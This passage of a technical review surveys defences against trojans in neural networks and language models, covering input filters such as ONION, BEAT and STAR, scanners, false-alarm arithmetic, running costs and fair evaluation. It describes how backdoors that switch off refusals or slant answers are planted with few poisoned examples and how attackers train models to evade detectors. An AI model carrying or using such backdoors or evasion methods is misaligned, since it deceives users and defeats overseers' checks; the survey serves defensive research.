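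An attacker who knows about these checks can weaken them. When Yu and colleagues planted trojans without changing the head of a clean network, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on German traffic signs, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one point. Feeding the noise in one block earlier raised the detection rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but they did not test an attacker who also prepares for that change.

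Evading MM-BD took more effort. Wang and colleagues trained a trojaned network to keep the target label's margin in line with the others. The network's p-value was 0.34, well above the level that would flag it as trojaned, and the attack still succeeded 96.0% of the time. Clean accuracy was 88.75%, a few points lower than in their other networks. A single pass through the training data took almost eleven hours, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training, which would slow an attacker down but hardly prevent the attack.

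### What to do with a positive result

A positive result doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the network. Wang and colleagues found false alarms on clean networks when one class had far more training pictures than the rest. MM-BD did worse on point clouds (sets of points that describe three-dimensional shapes), where it flagged two of ten clean networks and missed three of ten trojaned ones. The team suggests that natural triggers, like those in the BaDExpert tests, explain these weaker results.

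The simplest response is to use a different network, if there is one. If not, knowing the suspected target label still helps, because Wang and colleagues point out that the network's predictions of other labels may still be trustworthy. A door camera could admit most employees automatically and ask a guard to check anyone it identifies as the chief executive. If the network recognises 2,622 equally common people, the guard would have to check about one clean face in 2,600. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of all clean inputs would need checking, which could be too many to do by hand. The defender could then run a slower input detector on only the inputs that receive the suspected label.

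This arrangement fails if the check identifies the wrong label or the trojan has several target labels. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition and will accept any harmless label, unless the model outputs the suspected label.

The defender can also try to suppress the trojan. Wang and colleagues limit how strongly each neuron can respond, setting the limits as low as possible without changing the network's scores on clean pictures much. This changes how the network runs but not its trained weights. With 20 clean pictures per class, it cut average attack success on CIFAR-10 to between 1.8% and 12.2% for eight of their ten attacks, and clean accuracy fell by about one to four points. The other two attacks used a faint chessboard pattern and still succeeded more than 99% of the time. MM-BD had detected most of those trojans, but the limits had little effect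 on them because the pattern barely raised the activations inside the network.

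## Triggers in text and large language models

A filter can slightly change every pixel in a picture of a stop sign and leave the sign recognisable, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. A defender can delete a word, replace it or rewrite the sentence, and any of these can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from a film review, for example, can reverse its verdict.

The label-frequency tests used for images can also be applied to a text classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, because it has a few labels to count. A large language model has no such short list, since it writes open-ended answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The trojan may also have no fixed target. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies trojans that switch off a model's refusals. The trigger makes the model carry out whatever harmful request comes with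 it, so every triggered prompt gets a different answer.

Removing or flagging odd words works mainly against triggers that look out of place, and many text triggers don't. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long templates, themes and language cues as triggers, as well as single tokens. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes another kind, made of short strings scattered through a conversation. Of the input-side defences, testing how an input changes the model's responses carries over best to text, because it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. However, the main method of this kind covers only one type of trojan.

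Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built some of the hardest triggers to filter. One of their models answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Another slants its answer towards redistribution only if the user both claims a link to the federal government and asks for a policy position. A defender could not remove either trigger by deleting a particular word.

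### How much poison a trojan needs

Developers often fine-tune a public language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. According to Li and colleagues, researchers studying these attacks most often assume that the attacker slips poisoned examples into that set. An attacker can also upload a finished model or an adapter, which is a small add-on file that modifies a public model.

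The number of poisoned examples can be small. Yi and colleagues planted trojans with 50 poisoned examples in a set of 150. Attack success fell gradually as they reduced the 50 to 10. Haselhorst and colleagues put the trigger in about 5% of their examples. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops*, say that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data. They describe an earlier attack that always succeeded on one dataset with about 3% poisoned data, although larger models needed more poisoned data.

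Further training may not remove the trojan. Haselhorst and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which trojans survived ordinary fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and adversarial training. Adversarial training can also make the trigger harder to detect.

An attack that works on one model may fail on another. When Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions, those that edit a model's weights directly had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. A trojan meant to carry over from one language to another failed completely on models with one to four billion parameters.

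### Deleting words that don't fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that make a sentence less fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of n words,

P = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to word wᵢ after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50.

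ONION calculates the perplexity P₀ of the whole sentence with GPT-2, a public language model. It then leaves out each word in turn and calculates the perplexity Pᵢ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is P₀ − Pᵢ, so a high score means the sentence reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and gives the rest of the sentence to the suspect network. It needs no access to that network's weights, and it uses clean examples only to tune the threshold.

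ONION can give rare but harmless words suspicion scores as high as those of triggers. In the triggered review "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", it deleted the trigger "tq", which scored 211.49, but also "Jagger", which scored 85.85. The word "soccer" in a clean review scored 86.90, slightly above the 86.88 of a real trigger, "mb", in another review, so no threshold would have removed "mb" and kept "soccer".

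Qi and colleagues tested ONION on classifiers of film reviews, tweets and news articles. The triggers were rare or common words, or a fixed sentence, inserted into the text. ONION lowered attack success by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. A defender who has no clean data for tuning can set the threshold to 0. On film reviews, this lowered attack success by 57.6 points and clean accuracy by 2.2 points.

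ONION's defence depends on finding the trigger word itself. In one test, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered reviews, and the attack succeeded on 18.1% of those 690. Perhaps half of those successes were ordinary mistakes, since the network also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews. The attack succeeded on all 222 reviews that kept their trigger, no matter how many other words ONION had removed.

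Fluent triggers are much harder to remove with ONION. When the trigger was a whole sentence, attack success on film reviews fell only from 100% to 75.6% in one network. The words of a normal sentence depend on one another, so removing any one of them often makes the text less fluent. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION works poorly against trigger sentences that suit their context, triggers made by substituting words, and triggers that consist of a grammatical structure.

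ONION also gave uneven results on language models. Yi and colleagues used it as a detector, scoring each prompt by its largest drop in perplexity. On one set of harmful requests, its AUROC was 0.933 for an invented Latin-sounding trigger phrase but 0.670 for a single-word trigger. On a second set, its AUROC for the single-word trigger was 0.431, worse than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 5%, ONION caught at most 4% of prompts with that trigger.

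### Paraphrasing the whole text

Paraphrasing can disrupt a trigger that has no odd word to delete. The usual method is back-translation, in which a program translates the text into another language and back. This should preserve the meaning while changing the wording and grammar. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that this method removes a considerable number of grammatical triggers.

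Yi and colleagues tested a detector based on the same idea. It translates a prompt into German and back, then measures how much the model's answer changes. Against trojans planted by fine-tuning, its average AUROC was 0.873 on one set of requests and 0.901 on the other. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught only 48.7% and 38.1% of triggered prompts. Harmless changes of wording also alter a language model's answers, so the threshold probably has to be set too high to catch the rest. For a grammatical trigger, the AUROC was only 0.655.

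Translation may leave invented names unchanged, and any good paraphrase should preserve a trigger that depends on meaning. For example, a gushing message about Harry Potter will still be gushing after an accurate rewrite. A rewrite that drops the enthusiasm may stop the trojan, but it also loses part of what the user wanted to say.

### Adding a request the model should refuse

BEAT, the method in *Probe before You Talk*, joins the unaltered suspect prompt to a probe. The probe is a request the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database. If the suspect prompt contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model tends to stop refusing the probe too. Ordinary prompts, and harmful ones without a trigger, have little effect on the refusal.

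BEAT resembles STRIP, which blends a suspect image with other images, but BEAT joins two texts, so the trigger's words stay intact. The trigger's new position shouldn't matter much, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that attack success was nearly the same wherever the trigger appeared in the prompt.

The defender samples ten responses to the probe alone, and ten to the probe followed by the suspect prompt. BEAT keeps only the first ten words of each, because a refusal normally comes at the start. A small public language network converts each of these openings into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BEAT then calculates the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance, between the two sets of responses:

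D = min Σ fᵢⱼ · d(Yᵢ, Y′ⱼ).

Yᵢ is a response to the probe alone, Y′ⱼ is a response to the combined prompt, and d is the distance between their meanings. Each response has a weight of 1/10, and fᵢⱼ is the weight moved from Yᵢ to Y′ⱼ. The minimum is over all ways of moving the weight.

Suppose the model refuses the probe all ten times, two refusals are 0.05 apart, and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.8 apart. If the model still refuses all ten times with an ordinary prompt, D is 0.05. If it refuses only once with a triggered prompt, D is 0.1·0.05 + 0.9·0.8 = 0.725. BEAT flags the prompt if D exceeds a threshold.

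To choose the probe, the defender tries several harmful requests and keeps the one with the most consistent responses. If the model sometimes complied with the probe even without a trigger, adding one could change the result less. The method needs only text from the model, so it works on services that don't reveal weights or probabilities.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on three triggers planted by fine-tuning in Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five trojans planted in Llama 2 by poisoning its human-feedback training. BEAT's average AUROC was about 0.996, and it caught every triggered prompt at a false-positive rate of 5%. The AUROC for a grammatical trigger was lower, at 0.937 with one probe and 0.965 with three, possibly because joining the prompt and probe disturbs their structure.

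These figures apply only to trojans that switch off refusals. If a trojan slants answers about policy, the model could still refuse the probe, and BEAT would have no change to detect. BEAT also needs a model that already refuses harmful requests.

Yi and colleagues considered attackers who adapt by using a grammatical trigger or by poisoning fewer examples. With only ten poisoned examples, BEAT's AUROC was still above 0.99. Neither attack trains the model to ignore a trigger that arrives with a second request. Such training would undermine BEAT's main assumption.

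Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on only four language models, and it may do less well on others. Li and colleagues paired attacks with defences under the same conditions and found that how well a defence worked depended on both the type of model and its safety training. A model that refuses less firmly would give BEAT a weaker signal.

### Reasoning that depends too much on the prompt

Many language models work through a problem in words before they answer. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in this written reasoning. In one of the paper's attacks, the model correctly works out that some workers planted 6 trees, then multiplies by 2.1 and answers 12.6. The extra step reads smoothly but is unexpected given the reasoning before it.

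STAR measures how much the prompt x raises the probability of each token rₜ in the reasoning:

sₜ = log p(rₜ | x, r₍<t₎) − log p(rₜ | r₍<t₎),

where r₍<t₎ is the reasoning up to that point. Ordinary prompts raise some of these probabilities too, since a question about trees makes the word "trees" more likely. STAR therefore looks for a sustained rise, with a running total

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2),

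and flags the response if the total passes 8.5. It skips the first ten tokens, because the model can predict little from so short a text.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. Then sₜ is the natural logarithm of 900, about 6.8, which adds 4.8 to the total. Two such tokens in a row bring the total to 9.6, which is enough to raise an alarm. A token whose probability doubles has an sₜ of about 0.7 and lowers the total by 1.3.

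The defender needs the model's token probabilities but no clean examples or second model. Park and colleagues tested three attacks on five sets of reasoning problems. With Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of eight billion parameters, the AUROC was at least 0.988 in every test. Detection was less consistent with other models. The AUROC was about 0.75 for a Ministral model of the same size on two sets of maths problems, and 0.75 for a larger Qwen3 model on one attack in a letter-manipulation task.

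The comparison with ONION is less informative. ONION's AUROC was often near 0.5, which Park and colleagues attribute to the fluency of the attacks, but one trigger was "@_@", which is out of place in a normal sentence. The paper's appendix describes applying ONION to the model's output tokens, which may explain why it missed a trigger in the input.

These attacks add instructions or doctored worked examples to the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged, so the results concern hidden instructions rather than trojaned networks. Park and colleagues expect STAR to work on trained trojans too, but they haven't tested this. Such trojans could be harder to detect because the harmful rule is in the weights. If the reasoning repeats the trigger, the model may assign the false step a high probability even without the prompt, which would lower STAR's score.

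Park and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that distorts the reasoning from its first step, before STAR starts counting. The results only partly support their conclusion that an attacker cannot evade STAR and still succeed often. For one Qwen3 model on common-sense questions, AUROC fell to 0.456, but attack success also fell, from 95.2% to 8.0%. On yes-or-no questions, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against the larger Qwen3 model, and STAR caught only 24.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. Against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack succeeded 60.0% of the time and STAR caught almost none.

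### Feeding a model its own answers

BEAT and STAR check individual prompts, but a buyer may instead want to test the whole model before using it. Random noise can make a trojaned image classifier's predictions drift towards its target label. Hasan and Hossain looked for a similar drift in language models by using each answer as the next prompt.

They fine-tuned six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters to give malicious outputs in response to certain requests. They then ran loops of up to ten steps, each starting from one of 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke. In one loop that started with "Can you help me?", the model asked what kind of data the user had, then asked for the data, and produced a malicious output at the sixth step.

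Malicious outputs appeared in 23 of the 120 loops, compared with 1 of 120 when the researchers repeated the same starting prompt ten times. At least one loop exposed the trojan in each of the six models except Gemma 3, which never produced a malicious output.

The test also raised false alarms in two loops, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2, because its keyword search matched innocent mentions of surveillance. If a single hit is enough to reject a model, the test wrongly rejected one of six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but that cut-off was chosen from these same results and needs testing on new data.

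A bigger problem is that backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, far above the 1% to 3% that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. They explain that the loop makes the model write something like a user's message, and most user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. The model therefore writes a trigger and responds to it at the next step. With realistic poisoning, it would be much less likely to write one. The defender also has to recognise a malicious output, which is easy when the trojan prints the name of an attack but hard when it puts a subtle error in a program.

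### Scanning open-weight models

A defender who has the model's weights can search for the trigger directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that does this. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first makes the model reproduce text memorised during training, which may include poisoned examples, and picks out suspicious strings. It then returns a ranked list of possible triggers, scored by their effects on the model's output probabilities and on its attention heads, the parts that control which earlier words influence the next one. A trigger that forces one answer should make the output less random, similar to the low entropy that STRIP uses to detect triggers in images.

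This approach depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a trojan they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. A trojan triggered by topic and tone, like the Harry Potter one, has no fixed string for the model to memorise.

One method looks for abnormal processing inside the model. The defender trains a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the trojan, because these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and examines those where their activations differ most.

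For the Harry Potter trojan, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. For the trojan that needed both a federal link and a policy question, the gap was much smaller, at 7.0 and 3.7. Related prompts can also point to the trigger's subject, so the defender doesn't have to guess its exact form. However, some of the test prompts must come close to that subject, and Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included such prompts.

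*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a trojan designed to evade detection, found that some techniques could identify poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

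## False alarms, running costs and independent tests

### What an alarm is worth

The decision trees that screened handwritten digits in 2017 caught 99.8% of triggered inputs but wrongly flagged 12.2% of clean ones. If a detector with those rates screened a million inputs, and one in 10,000 carried a trigger, it would flag nearly all of the 100 triggered inputs but also about 122,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real.

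In general, let p be the share of inputs that carry a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N inputs, pN carry a trigger and the detector flags d·pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are clean, and it flags f·(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

This share is called precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula for rare events of any kind, and notes that precision falls towards zero as the event gets rarer.

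For half the alarms to be real, true and false alarms must be equally common, so p·d = (1 − p)·f and

f = p·d / (1 − p).

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.998, f must be about 0.01%, or one clean input in 10,000. The decision trees' false-alarm rate was more than 1,200 times higher. Improving their detection rate would hardly help, because they already miss only one trigger in 500. The table shows the share of alarms that are real when the detection rate is 99.8%.

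| False-positive rate | Half of inputs triggered | One in 100 triggered | One in 10,000 triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 89% | 7.6% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

Many published tests, including STRIP's, use equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in real use. The defender doesn't know what share of inputs carry the trigger, because the attacker chooses how often to use it, and if there is no attack, every alarm is false.

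Software that detects intrusions on computer networks has long had the same problem. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that it needs a very low false-positive rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and reports that most machine-learning detectors in the field still had rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions reaching one in a thousand.

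To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a defender needs to run it on about 30,000 clean inputs without a single false alarm, which is three times the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. A detector with a rate of exactly 0.01% would raise no alarm on that many inputs about 5% of the time.

### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but some detectors stop working before the false-alarm rate reaches 0.01%. STRIP's threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean entropy of clean pictures for a 1% rate, and 3.72 below it for 0.01%. In the CIFAR-10 network, where the mean is 0.97 bits and the standard deviation is 0.30, the 0.01% threshold is −0.15 bits. Entropy is never negative, so the detector would never raise an alarm.

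Detectors with coarse scores can fail even when the target false-positive rate is 1%. *IDEA* (2026) tested several detectors on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, with thresholds set on 1,000 clean steps. SCALE-UP flagged no steps, clean or triggered, evidently because too many clean steps had its highest score, which then became the threshold. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, at an actual false-positive rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of steps with any other trigger.

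AUROC hides such failures. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and comparing detectors only over false-positive rates that an operator could tolerate.

The false-positive rate can also depend on training data that the buyer of a network never sees. *RPP* (2026) tested detectors on networks whose training classes ranged from equal in size to very unequal. With equal classes, IBD-PSC caught an average of 91% of triggered samples over ten tests and flagged 10% of clean ones. With the most unequal classes, it caught 43% of triggered samples and flagged 24% of clean ones. An alarm in that case is weak evidence, since a triggered sample is less than twice as likely as a clean one to set it off.

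### After the alarm

Checking each of the 122,000 alarms in the example for ten seconds would take a person about 340 hours and uncover at most 100 triggers. Refusing flagged inputs without checking them takes less work, and a visitor refused at a door can try again. But a visitor who is flagged once will probably be flagged again, and a car has to respond to road signs, so it can't reject those inputs.

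Counting the alarms by label, as in a prediction-distribution check, wouldn't reveal this trojan either. If the false alarms are spread evenly over ten labels, each label receives about 12,200, with a standard deviation of about 105. The trojan adds 100 alarms to the target label, which is less than one standard deviation.

Another option is to purify only the flagged inputs, so that most clean inputs pass through unaltered. DataElixir, a defence that Yu and colleagues compared with SemPurify, works this way. It did well on CIFAR-10, averaging 88.6% clean accuracy and 1.3% attack success. On Imagenette, clean accuracy against a Blended trigger was 86.2%, the same as without a defence, but the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute such results to triggers that DataElixir's detector misses, which reach the classifier unpurified.

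### Combining detectors

Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of inputs with triggers and flag 1% of clean ones. If their errors were independent, a defender who acted only when both agreed would wrongly flag 0.01% of clean inputs, the rate in the example, but would catch only about 90% of inputs with triggers. A defender more worried about missed triggers could act when either detector raises an alarm. That would cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.25% but nearly double the false-positive rate, to 1.99%.

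Detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a sign half covered in snow looks odd to most of them. If c is the correlation between two detectors' false alarms, both flag a clean input with probability

f₁f₂ + c·√(f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂)).

With f₁ = f₂ = 1% and c = 0.3, this is 0.31%, or 31 times the rate that multiplication suggests.

Missed triggers overlap for a similar reason. Suppose half of all attacks use patches and half use warps, and each of two detectors misses 5% of patches and 95% of warps. Each detector alone misses 50% of attacks. Both miss 0.25% of patches and 90.25% of warps, so adding the second detector lowers the overall miss rate only to about 45%, not to the 25% found by multiplying the detectors' overall miss rates.

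Tests by Guo and colleagues show this pattern. STRIP, ShrinkPad, DeepSweep and the frequency detector had AUROCs between 0.891 and 0.989 against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, but between 0.461 and 0.531, about the same as guessing, against WaNet, which warps the image. Running all four would catch patches reliably but give almost no protection against warps.

Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences, which makes sense if the layers have different weaknesses. STEP's two tests for speech are an example, because each works well against triggers that the other handles poorly. An attacker who knows the layers will look for a trigger that all of them miss, so the combination needs its own evaluation against that attacker.

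### Time per input

A single simple transformation takes almost no time to run. Yu and colleagues timed six defences on 50 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, using one Nvidia A100 GPU. The last column extrapolates these times to a million pictures processed one after another.

| Defence | What it does | Seconds per picture | A million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | One transformation | 0.0047 | 1.3 hours |
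| BDMAE | Repeated masking and restoring | 0.21 | 2.4 days |
| SemPurify | Blurring and guided diffusion | 0.51 | 5.9 days |
| ZIP | Blurring and diffusion | 1.04 | 12 days |
| SampDetox | Two rounds of noise and diffusion | 12.2 | 141 days |
| DataElixir | Detection and diffusion | 15.3 | 177 days |

A camera that produces 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so of these six only ShrinkPad could keep up on one processor. SemPurify is quick for a diffusion method but needs 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 0.1 for ShrinkPad.

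A graphics processor can run many copies of a picture together, so the time taken rises more slowly than the number of queries. Gao and colleagues measured 6.1 milliseconds for STRIP with ten blended copies, 1.32 times the 4.6 milliseconds of an ordinary prediction. They found that ten copies were enough to separate clean traffic signs from triggered ones for one trigger. Guo and colleagues ran SCALE-UP's copies as one batch and measured a slowdown of about 5%.

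These delays stay small only if the processor has spare capacity. Ten extra copies require about ten times as much arithmetic, so a busy server would handle far fewer users. A customer who pays a hosted service for each query saves no money by sending copies together, and TeCo's 75 extra queries would make the bill 76 times as large.

Detectors that examine which pixels influenced a prediction can be slower than either approach. *MISA* (2021) describes one that took 93 to 290 milliseconds per picture, about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, and had a high false-positive rate of 13.8% to 15.5%.

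Diffusion is slow because the model has to run once for every step of noise it removes. *NADD* (2026), which purifies adversarial examples rather than trojan triggers, took 0.5 seconds for ten steps on a CIFAR-10 picture and 10.2 seconds for 200. On ImageNet, the times were 1.2 and 24.7 seconds. Slow defences also tend to be tested on less data. Sun and colleagues, for example, tried the diffusion purifier DiffPure on only 500 pictures because it took so long.

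A defender can save time by running diffusion only on suspicious inputs. If a quick detector flags 1% of a million pictures, SampDetox needs about 34 hours instead of the 141 days it would take to process them all. However, any trigger the detector misses reaches the classifier untreated.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, save time differently, by storing regions they have already checked. Their method, TRIM, divides a picture into regions, replaces one region at a time and checks whether the predicted label changes. Filling a region with a diffusion model took 5.87 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for an older method that copies nearby pixels. After 1,000 pictures, TRIM had to fill only 10% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on a ten-class set of ImageNet pictures. The saving is smaller for varied pictures, and the stored regions rarely match a trigger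 that changes every time. Input-specific triggers had the highest attack success rate against TRIM, at 16.3%.

### The 2025 evaluation

In a November 2025 review of 183 defence papers from nine AI and security conferences, Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% reported running times. About 73% of the defences had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker.

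Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four types of network and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (whose trigger is a faint pattern found by optimisation) and Narcissus (which keeps the correct labels on its poisoned pictures). They varied the share of training pictures that carried the trigger and kept every defence at its published default settings.

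The table gives SCALE-UP's average results on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Poisoned share of training data | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 62.4 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 62.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 61.2 |
| 20 | 84.3 | 55.5 |

The rise in attack success doesn't prove that SCALE-UP gets worse as poisoning increases. More poisoned images usually make a trojan more reliable, and Abad and colleagues report undefended attack success only as averages across all poisoning rates. The mix of attacks also changes with the poisoning rate. Narcissus poisons only the target class, and each class is 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% can't include it.

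The overall attack success rate is a bigger problem for SCALE-UP. Without a defence, the five attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on CIFAR-100, counting each attack and network equally. With SCALE-UP, the four attack success figures average 68%. This comparison is rough because some runs failed and the two averages may not cover the same ones, but it suggests that SCALE-UP stopped few attacks at its default settings.

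SCALE-UP also lowered clean accuracy when there was no trojan to find. The untrojaned networks averaged about 80% without a defence and 62.4% with SCALE-UP. If rejected pictures count as errors, this drop means that SCALE-UP rejected about 22% of the pictures that the networks would have classified correctly. The tests in *RPP* showed the same problem, with SCALE-UP's false-positive rate averaging 21% when the training classes were equal.

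BaDExpert, the only other detector in the study that screens inputs to a finished network, had the opposite fault and let most attacks succeed. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed at 80% to 82%, but attack success rose from 66.8% to 98.7% as the poisoned share increased. A detector that rejected almost nothing would give similar figures. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert had cut average attack success to 5.1%.

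The ImageNet-1K results for SCALE-UP look unreliable. The reported attack success rate was 33.4% on networks with no trojan, when about 0.1% would be normal for a thousand classes. One run in which every picture received the target label, averaged with two normal runs, would give exactly 33.4%. Clean accuracy was only about 20%, so something had clearly gone wrong, but the fault may lie in the set-up rather than in the detector's basic idea.

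Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences perform worse than they could. But a buyer who has never seen the trigger can't tune a detector to catch it, so results with default settings are a fair guide to what that buyer would get. The study covers only images and doesn't test ShrinkPad, STRIP, TeCo or any of the purifiers. It is good evidence that two detectors with excellent published scores did poorly in an independent test, but it provides little evidence about other input-side defences.

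Some existing trigger detectors work poorly on object detection, where a network finds and labels several things in one picture and an attacker may want it to overlook one of them. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) tested existing detectors on YOLO, a common object-detection network. SCALE-UP's AUROC was never above 0.510, and TeCo's averaged 0.578. The paper's own method, designed for object detection, scored at least 0.817.

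### What a fair test must contain

A fair test of an input-side defence starts by measuring the undefended network's clean accuracy and attack success rate, reported separately for each attack and poisoning rate. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects a weak defence or a strong attack.

The test also needs an untrojaned twin, a network trained in the same way on clean data and run behind the same defence. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading results can be without one. BackdoorBench, a widely used test platform, had trained the networks for three of its sixteen attacks with a fixed step size, which left them less accurate than they should have been, so defences that retrain the network appeared to improve it. For the WaNet attack, three such defences raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points once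 Xu and colleagues corrected the training schedule. Input-side defences don't retrain the network, but only the twin can separate the accuracy a filter ordinarily loses from its effects on a trojan. The 2017 autoencoder, for example, reduced accuracy more on the trojaned digit networks than on the trojan-free one.

The test triggers should break different assumptions. Testing a patch, an overlay, a warp, an input-specific pattern and a source-specific trigger is more informative than testing five kinds of patch. The tests should also include a large image dataset with many classes, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and clean inputs that are strange but harmless, such as the snowy sign.

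A purifier's results should include accuracy on triggered inputs as well as attack success. A detector's results should give the detection rate at a low, stated false-positive rate, with a threshold chosen on clean data that the test doesn't reuse. The test should include enough clean inputs to measure the false-positive rate, and the results should estimate how many alarms would be real if triggers were rare.

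Alongside these figures, evaluations should report the number of queries, the memory used, and the running time with and without the defence on the same hardware. They should also repeat the whole test with newly trained networks, because a single good run may be luck. In ten repetitions of a BadNets test, Abad and colleagues found that attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

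Finally, the test should include an attacker who knows the defence and can train the network to evade it. Pang and colleagues found that such attackers could evade most individual defences. Anyone who supplies a finished network can train it this way, so testing only against attackers who adjust the trigger is too weak. The results should also report how much clean accuracy and attack success the attacker lost by evading the defence, as the tests of TeCo did, because a trojan that escapes detection but rarely works is a much smaller threat.

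## What can be guaranteed and what cannot

### A trojan for one photograph

PoTrojan, the attack by Zou and colleagues, is a hard case for input-side defences because its trigger is one ordinary photograph. The attacker adds a few neurons to a finished network and leaves the original weights alone, so the network behaves exactly as before unless the new neurons fire. In the simplest version, a single extra neuron adds up the activations Aᵢ of the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ, and fires only if

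Σ wᵢAᵢ = θ,

where θ is the total that the chosen photograph produces. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that converts four binary digits into a number. The extra neuron fires when the digits add up to 4, which happens only for 1111, and the network then outputs about 14 instead of 15. Another version uses three neurons and fires when the total lies between θ and θ + 0.0001.

Zou and colleagues tried both versions at every layer of AlexNet and VGG16, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, using five photographs as triggers. Each trojan fired on its own photograph, and none fired on any of 1,000 others. They tested no defences, so what follows is inferred from the design.

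Pre-processing should work well, because the trojan fires only when the neuron's total falls within a range about 0.0001 wide. Suppose the neuron adds up 4,096 activations, and faint random noise in the picture shifts each one independently by about 0.001. The total then moves by about 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064, which is 640 times the width of the range. The trojan's chance of still firing is about one in 1,600. A fixed filter is less safe than random noise, because an attacker who knows the filter can calculate θ from the filtered photograph. The attacker could also widen the range, but then other pictures would be more likely to set off the trojan by accident.

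Anomaly detection looks much less promising. The photograph has normal pixel statistics and no patch to cut out. Blending or brightening it would stop the extra neuron from firing, so its label wouldn't be suspiciously stable, and STRIP and SCALE-UP should both miss it. A detector for labels that change too easily might do better. A defender with access to the weights could also notice a neuron with a strange activation function, but Zou and colleagues assume that the buyer receives compiled code or a chip.

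A prediction-distribution check on live traffic would miss a trigger used only once. Feeding the network noise or searching for large margins, as MM-BD does, would probably fail too. Random inputs almost never produce the right total, and the neuron's output is flat everywhere else, so a step-by-step search has no gradient to follow.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

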